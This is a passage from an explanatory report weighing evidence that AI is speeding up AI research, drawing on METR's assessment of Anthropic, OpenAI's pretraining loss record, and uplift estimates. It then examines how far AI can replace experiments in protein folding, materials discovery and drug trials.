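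Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. A company can double its pace by hiring more people and buying more chips while its reproduction number stays below 1. The number can also pass 1 unnoticed, because the amplification is slow at first. It may fall again as the easy discoveries run out, so the acceleration could end before machines invent much.

Companies also learn from one another through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose there are only two companies, and each gain at one leads in the next cycle to a gain 0.7 times as large at the same company and 0.4 times as large at its rival. Neither company could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev has no data on how much passes between companies, and a study inside one company would not measure it.

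## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A feedback loop should show up first in AI research, because the research improves the AI systems that help do it. Companies keep most of the figures that would reveal such a loop secret. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of these figures, and Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine many more.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

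Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

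The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's estimates of how much faster scores have risen since October 2025:

| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
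| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval accounts only for error in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. So the test scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. METR thought the figure for all developers might be lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

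A single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest class of model, could also explain the data on released models, without any lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well. If so, Anthropic still sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate.

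### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the faster pace began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

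People were still running the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that a new training method, rather than help from AI, explains the recent speedup in AI progress. In 2024 OpenAI began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason at length before they answer. Its scores on the Epoch index then started rising about twice as fast, when AI agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI had caused this second speedup, the best models in the industry might by now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company has doubled its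 pace once, as one would expect if Anthropic had adopted the same training method a year later.

This explanation fits the start of the acceleration well, and METR partly agrees about that period. What keeps the pace up now is harder to explain. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so the year-long duration of Anthropic's doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible.

METR saw evidence on this that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though they can dispute the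 1.9. METR took no payment, but it noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic.

### From double the progress to ten times the research

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a research uplift of about ten. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

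1. Models improve because developers use more training compute and because better algorithms get more out of it. If growth in compute has not sped up, algorithms have to supply the whole increase, so they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress varies with the square root of each. For algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra compute, researchers have to get 4 to 9 times as much done.
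3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about ten.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. This would help far more than having ten times as many staff, because a team of ten never gets ten times as much done per hour as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

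The result is close to what Anthropic's staff believe. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Squaring a number also magnifies any error in it. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 in the first step is what one gets if algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. Keeping that assumption and leaving out the third step, METR's other estimates give very different answers:

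| Overall pace of progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.9 to 4.8 times | 15 to 23 times |

The second step assumes that thinking can partly replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu's data neither confirm nor rule out. If the two were strong complements, so that more thinking helped little without more compute, AI could hardly have made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast unless it had also found ways to learn more from each experiment. So anyone who accepts both METR's doubling and the 80% has some reason to think a compute shortage is less of an obstacle than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies.

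### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automating the research is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. It was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

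In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is partly a forecast, so it doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the pace of progress.

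### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published earlier in the year, reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of that code. The company warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

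Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what the eightfold increase in code implies for research as a whole. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest economic model their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Surprisingly, the answer hardly changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for other research work. When it is a poor substitute, researchers soon have all the code they need and turn to other things. They would produce eight times as much in their remaining coding hours only if AI had made those hours extremely productive. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough:

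| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The count of lines is a bigger problem, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up unimportant code the most gives an uplift of only about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs that are barely worth having, because writing them now takes so little effort. Kwa gives the example of METR's own staff, who have built things like a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

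Kwa still thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with planning experiments or interpreting results. It is far below Cotra's ten, even though the periods they cover are only a few months apart. AI may have improved a great deal over the summer. But Cotra's method also gives an uplift close to 2.5 if Anthropic's overall pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 rather than doubled.

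The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams falls between the two. Workers elsewhere reported smaller gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Respondents reported a larger gain in speed, about threefold. No one in either survey could compare their work with what they would have done without AI.

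### Choosing the next experiment

Writing code faster helps only if researchers choose the right things to try. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes such choices, using 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had made the better choice. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

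Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, the April model would make the better choice more than half the time only if people's choices left room for improvement over two-thirds of the time. Researchers probably do better than that. The test is more useful for comparing successive models, and a gain of 13 percentage points in five months is fast.

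Claude does much better when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to become 52 times faster.

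In a longer project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

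Anthropic says judgement about which problems matter is still mainly a human strength, but argues that AI can achieve a lot without that judgement, since most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That may well be true of AI research. But the company has more ideas than it can pursue, and code review has become a bottleneck because people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

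### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers measure the model's average error on text it has not seen, called its loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record in November so that companies could use the measure in shared safety standards.

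The drop in loss between models looks small. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

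*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI measured for its models on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes less than a year at the new rate and would have taken nearly seven at the old one. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

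Part of the contrast comes from slow earlier progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model code-named Spud then combined two years of delayed research in about March 2026. Ordinary human work released all at once would bend the trend line at the same point. Ord also suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

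Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which companies do after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about loss and includes Anthropic's own loss curve.

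OpenAI's losses started falling faster in 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index of capabilities showed a matching change in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively explains the gap by differences in how much models gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Until somebody tests this explanation, the sevenfold figure is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved suddenly, but much weaker evidence that AI is improving itself.

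Pachocki thinks a run of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI found most of them, the loss record would become much stronger evidence of a feedback loop.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He published this in September, before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record came out.

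One of Naam's arguments was that there were no signs of acceleration. That is now hard to defend for Anthropic, even if the true figure is nearer 1.4 than 2, and OpenAI's pretraining has clearly sped up as well. He is still right that nobody has observed a runaway.

His other arguments have held up better. He thinks real research is much harder than the tests, and METR's published evidence comes mainly from tests. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that research may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra's third step similarly assumes that the uplift has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. He and Cotra disagree about whether AI will improve fast enough to provide that growing uplift.

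A rough calculation from the staff polls supports Naam's conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but suggests it falls short by a factor of about two rather than 5 to 10. On METR's main trend, Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year on the index, or about 17 points between March and October 2026. Over those months, the staff's estimate of their own uplift rose from about 4 to about 12, or roughly 7% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration needs 15% per point. But the two polls asked different questions in different ways, and Anthropic's index may not use quite the same scale as Epoch's, so the 7% could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

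### Whether the speed-up compounds

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's graph can't show whether it does, because it uses a straight line after October 2025, which represents a faster but constant pace. If Anthropic's models keep gaining 29 points a year, they will gain about 14.5 points in six months. If that pace instead doubles every year, they will gain about 17, a difference that ordinary variation between models could hide. After two years, the gains would be 58 points at the constant pace and about 126 at the doubling pace.

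According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check how far ahead METR was able to look, or whether compute for experiments might run short.

Better tests would help only partly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, because the best models now score close to the maximum on many tests, which leaves little room to see further gains. A high score on gradable tasks may also not carry over to messy work such as deciding that a line of research is a dead end. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that such tests may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice, and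 propose tracking the automation and its effects more directly.

The most obvious gap is an experiment that measures how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than relying on staff opinion. METR ran a similar experiment with software developers in early 2025, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. AI made tasks take 19% longer, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) had trouble repeating the experiment. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably changed who took part. METR also could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several AI agents at once.

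Cunningham and colleagues want an experiment in which some teams get a better model than others, which would avoid that last problem. A company could give both groups the same compute and measure how much more efficient each made its algorithms. Repeating this with every new model would show whether each generation adds more to research than the last, which test scores and lines of code can't show.

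## How far can thinking and simulation replace experiments?

AI researchers can test most of their ideas on computers, often within days, but inventors of drugs and materials have to wait for results from cells, furnaces and patients. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Kelly and Amodei that such waits would hold back even very fast thinkers. But in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their 2025 book, they argue that better thinkers need fewer experiments and can get quicker answers from the ones they still need.

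### Ways of trading thought for tests

They suggest that a very intelligent AI could:

- work out the answer from observations that already exist, much as some robots learn their movements entirely in simulation
- find a test that is just as reliable but faster
- run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results
- run several tests together and do the extra thinking needed to untangle the data
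- build better instruments, such as a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug the AI wants to try
- build something that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, and skip the test

Some of these methods can save a lot of work. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, a laboratory that runs it 25 times and accepts the majority result will be right about 98% of the time. A chemist can find the one active compound among 1,000 with a single round of ten tests instead of 1,000 separate tests. The chemist numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and mixes one pool for each digit, containing every compound with a 1 in that position. The pools that react show which digits of the active compound's number are 1, and the other digits are 0.

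Both calculations depend on assumptions that often fail in biology. The 25 tests have to go wrong independently. If a drug is harmless to mouse cells but poisonous to human ones, every test on mouse cells will give the same wrong answer. The pools work only if exactly one compound is active and the others don't interfere with it.

Designing for every possibility also has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which engineers programmed with two clocks, one that used general relativity and one that didn't, so that the satellites would work either way. A chemist can rarely hedge like this, because a patient has to take one particular molecule.

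Einstein is also their main example of how much a clever person can learn from old data. They say physicists waited eight years to test general relativity on new data, at the solar eclipse of 1919, but that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory sooner because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years seem to start in 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the Sun should bend starlight and got half the right figure. He corrected it in 1915 by completing the theory, without new observations of starlight, which supports their point.

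But old data can also mislead clever people. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unseen planet should be, and observers found Neptune there. He later explained the oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. The reasoning was much the same both times, and people had to look through a telescope to find out which planet was real.

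The Human Genome Project shows that people can speed up a bottleneck by working on it directly. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. Researchers finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and they mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. These improvements came too late to shorten the project by more than about 13%, but later projects benefited fully, and a laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in about a day. DNA sequencing suits this approach unusually well, though, because machines can read many fragments at once and researchers don't have to wait for an organism to age.

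Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments is probably "a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem" as a constraint, but they don't say how much weaker. Results from several fields where AI has already taken over part of the work give some idea.

### AlphaFold and the structures it learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape could take a laboratory months or years. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted many protein shapes to within about the width of an atom. The organizers compared the predictions with shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

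AlphaFold is probably the best example so far of computation replacing an experiment, but it depended on many earlier experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured and put in a public archive since 1971. The program also used the genetic sequences of many species, because two parts of a protein that tend to change together as species evolve are probably touching in the folded shape.

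DeepMind has released over 1,000 predictions for every measured structure in the training data. So although the measuring was slow, it only had to happen once, as the reader who objected to Kelly had suggested. Few other fields have such a large and tidy record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved only about 2,000 new drugs in its history, and companies often don't publish why their other candidates failed. A program predicting what a new kind of drug does in patients would have far less data to learn from.

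A later version, AlphaFold 3 (2024), also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules, including many drugs. It mostly predicts static structures, but many proteins move between several shapes. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) finds that predicted structures can support a successful drug programme when the target protein stays mainly in one shape that a drug can bind to. But even a perfectly accurate structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

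### Predicted crystals and real ones

In 2023 DeepMind reported that another of its programs, GNoME, had predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. The main database of known inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries, according to *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Each prediction is unconfirmed until somebody makes the crystal, and making so many by hand would take far too long.

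Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built an automated laboratory, the A-Lab, for work of this kind. It cost $2 million, had three robot arms and eight furnaces, and could make and test up to 200 samples a day, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. An algorithm compared the X-ray pattern with the predicted one to determine whether the synthesis had worked, and changed the recipe if it hadn't. The A-Lab's developers reported that it made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 with some human help.

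Even at that pace, one A-Lab would need nearly 1,800 years to attempt all of GNoME's predictions. More money could shorten the wait, because the tests don't depend on one another and can run in parallel. A thousand A-Labs would cost about $2 billion to build and could finish in under two years.

Leeman and colleagues went through all 43 of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab had misidentified most of them, and the few it identified correctly were already known.

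The most common problem was that real crystals can be disordered. If a chemist dissolves potassium chloride in sodium chloride, the sodium and potassium atoms share the same set of positions more or less at random. The A-Lab took its targets from a database that contained only ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. The database left out disordered crystals partly because they take a lot of computing to model. About two thirds of the "new" materials were probably known disordered compounds that the algorithm had misidentified as new ordered ones. Chemists often can't tell the two apart with X-rays if the elements have similar numbers of electrons.

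According to Helix (2026), the A-Lab's developers replied that "novel" had meant missing from their databases, which were not exhaustive. That answers only part of the criticism, because Leeman and colleagues mostly used the same definition. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work, had also published extra evidence in December 2023 that the products contained the right ingredients, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. But a disordered compound can have the same ingredients as the ordered one, so this evidence doesn't show which one the robots made. According to Chemistry World, Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, and said that the aim had been to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

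The mistakes here were mainly in the thinking. The robots mixed, heated and measured quickly, but the software did not account for everything that could form, and it misinterpreted the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that a better mind would have avoided these mistakes. Leeman and colleagues think that a reliable AI tool for reading X-ray patterns would help the whole field. The case is still a warning about simulation, because the prediction and the check both left out disorder, so their agreement proved very little.

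### What automated laboratories can do

The A-Lab's developers reported that it failed on 17 of its 58 targets, or 29%. Leeman and colleagues concluded that it had found no new materials. The lab also needed people to keep it running. When Berkeley Lab described the system, researchers were still planning to add robots to restock supplies and change the starting ingredients.

Other automated laboratories have reportedly saved much more time. In one case, researchers using one to improve chemical reactions learned more in five days than people typically do in six months, or about 36 times faster. Human Progress' *Self-Driving Labs Are the New AI Asset* includes this result but adds that most of these laboratories do experiments that are relatively easy to automate.

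At Lila Sciences, an American company, AI systems propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results with little human help. In Brodsky's *The scientific sprint*, its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, says the company took four months to find new catalysts for making hydrogen that contain no platinum-group metals. Experts had estimated that conventional research would take a decade, which would make Lila 30 times faster.

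However, the decade is a guess, because nobody ran the slower search. Von Maltzahn also gave no failure rate. A hydrogen plant needs catalysts that last for years, and a four-month search can't show directly that they will. But the company says it can run thousands of experiments at the same time, so chemists with many quick reactions to test could work much faster while still running every test.

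### Eighteen months to a drug candidate

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills patients within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe the process:

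1. A program called PandaOmics combined data from patients' tissue samples with information about how genes interact and with text from papers, trials and grant applications. It ranked a protein called TNIK as the best target.
2. Another program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. It worked from structures of the protein that other scientists had already measured.
3. Chemists made the most promising molecules and tested them. Some of these gripped TNIK tightly, but liver enzymes broke them down too fast and they didn't dissolve well.
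4. The team redesigned the molecules to fix these faults, and tested the best one in mice and rats.

The work took about 18 months from choosing the target to naming a candidate, a molecule good enough to prepare for human trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time for early discovery at 2.5 to 4 years, while *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* (2026) puts it at 3 to 5. So AI seems to have saved 1 to 3.5 years. Insilico still makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules in the laboratory for each programme.

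The company also checked its choice of targets without waiting for trials. It trained PandaOmics on data from before a certain date, then looked at whether the program picked targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This is a good use of old data, but it only shows that the program can predict which targets will interest the industry, and many of those turn out not to work.

### Years of trials

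In the first human trial, 78 healthy volunteers took rentosertib or a placebo to test the drug's safety. In the next trial, phase 2a, 71 patients at 22 sites in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main aim was again to test safety, but researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath.

At the highest dose, that volume rose by an average of 98.4 ml, while in the placebo group it fell by 20.3 ml. The rise is more than the roughly 80 ml that *TechBio 3.0* gives as the smallest change that matters to patients. But each group had only about 18 people, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo (Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*).

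By a rough calculation from these intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 ml in the placebo's favour to 250 ml in the drug's. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* (2026) calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant, but the published intervals don't quite support that. Some patients also stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea.

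Insilico then skipped the larger phase 2b trial that often comes next and went straight to a phase 3 trial in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Skipping it saves time but makes the final trial riskier. About 320 patients at 47 centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the trial registry gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a list of AI drugs in human trials.

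Insilico named its drug candidate in early 2021. If the trial keeps to its schedule, the drug will have spent about a year and a half in discovery and more than eight and a half years in later stages. If discovery had taken the usual 2.5 to 4 years, the whole process would have taken 11 to 13 years instead of about ten. AI would therefore have shortened it by roughly 9% to 20%, not counting the time a regulator takes to decide.

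### How much of a trial is biology

The slow pace of change in the lungs explains only part of the delay, because each patient in the 37-month phase 3 trial takes the drug for only 12 months. Finding patients probably takes up most of the other 25. On that schedule, each centre has to enrol about one patient every four months. Doubling the number of centres might save a year without any advance in biology or AI.

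Other late-stage drugs show the same pattern. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimize an antibody for severe asthma and is testing it in two trials of 786 people each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval of the drugs that people describe as AI-designed. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In two large trials, about 70% of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics identified the compound in 2020, so reaching a decision will have taken about seven years, even though the effect can be measured in 16 weeks. Safety studies account for some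 of the difference, since a drug that people take for years needs longer observation, but much of it is recruitment, paperwork and waiting for one trial to finish before starting the next.

It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus used a physics simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the protein it aimed at was already a known target. BioPharma Dive reported that the company had been working on such a drug for a decade by the time its phase 2 trial succeeded. Nimbus's research president told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". According to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had not fully approved any AI drug by October 2026.

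### Fewer failures

Better thinking could help even if every trial took as long as before, because most trials fail. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs that enter phase 1 move on, then 33% of those in phase 2, then 25% to 30% of those in phase 3. About 6 or 7 in 100 get through all three, so companies have to start 14 to 17 drugs for each success. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, where companies first find out whether a drug seems to work, they would need to start only 7 to 9. Companies could then produce about twice as many drugs with the same number of patients and hospitals.

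The evidence for such an improvement is still thin. AI-discovered drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the advantage might not last into later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and a safe, well-designed molecule can still act on the wrong protein. Verge Genomics abandoned an AI-discovered drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, after an early trial.

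The cases so far compare like this:

| Case | What became faster | By how much | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Finding a protein's shape | From months or years to minutes or hours | Finding out whether a drug that acts on it helps patients |
| GNoME | Proposing new crystals | 11 times as many as the main database holds | Making them |
| A-Lab | Mixing, heating and measuring | 58 targets in 17 days | Identifying the products correctly |
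| Lila Sciences | Finding catalysts | 4 months against an estimated 10 years | Showing that they last for years |
| Rentosertib | Getting from target to candidate | 18 months against 2.5 to 5 years | Testing the drug in people |

None of these systems is nearly as clever as the AI Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, so the table can't set an upper limit on what better thinking could save. But the largest savings so far have come where researchers had huge amounts of data on the same question or could run many quick tests in parallel. A superhuman AI would start with the same shortage of data about human patients as everyone else, though it would probably make better use of what there is.

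### What would show that the waiting can shrink

If a trial enrolled all its patients within a few weeks and finished soon after the last one completed treatment, it would show that the institutional part of the delay can nearly disappear. At that pace, rentosertib's phase 3 trial would take a little over a year instead of three.

Cutting the biological part is harder, because it requires predicting what a drug will do before it has had time to act. Insilico Medicine already uses a program called inClinico to forecast trial results. A company could test such a program fairly by publishing its forecasts for many trials before the results come in, including trials of drugs that work in new ways. The program would have to do much better than always predicting failure, which would be right about two times in three for phase 2 trials. A program that passed could spare companies many hopeless trials.

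It would still not shorten the trial of a drug that works. Before accepting shorter trials, regulators would need to see early results match later ones, as with biomarkers. Rentosertib's trials will provide a little of this evidence, since phase 2a measured patients' breathing after 12 weeks and phase 3 will measure it after 52. If the early gain lasts the full 52 weeks, researchers will have some reason to try shorter trials for similar drugs. They won't know until about October 2029.

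## Can a machine invent without learning from people?

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had measured, and the programs behind rentosertib used papers and patients' tissue samples. Their results don't show how well a machine could invent with less human knowledge. Other systems have started with much less, including one that had little more than the rules of a board game.

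### Learning Go from the rules

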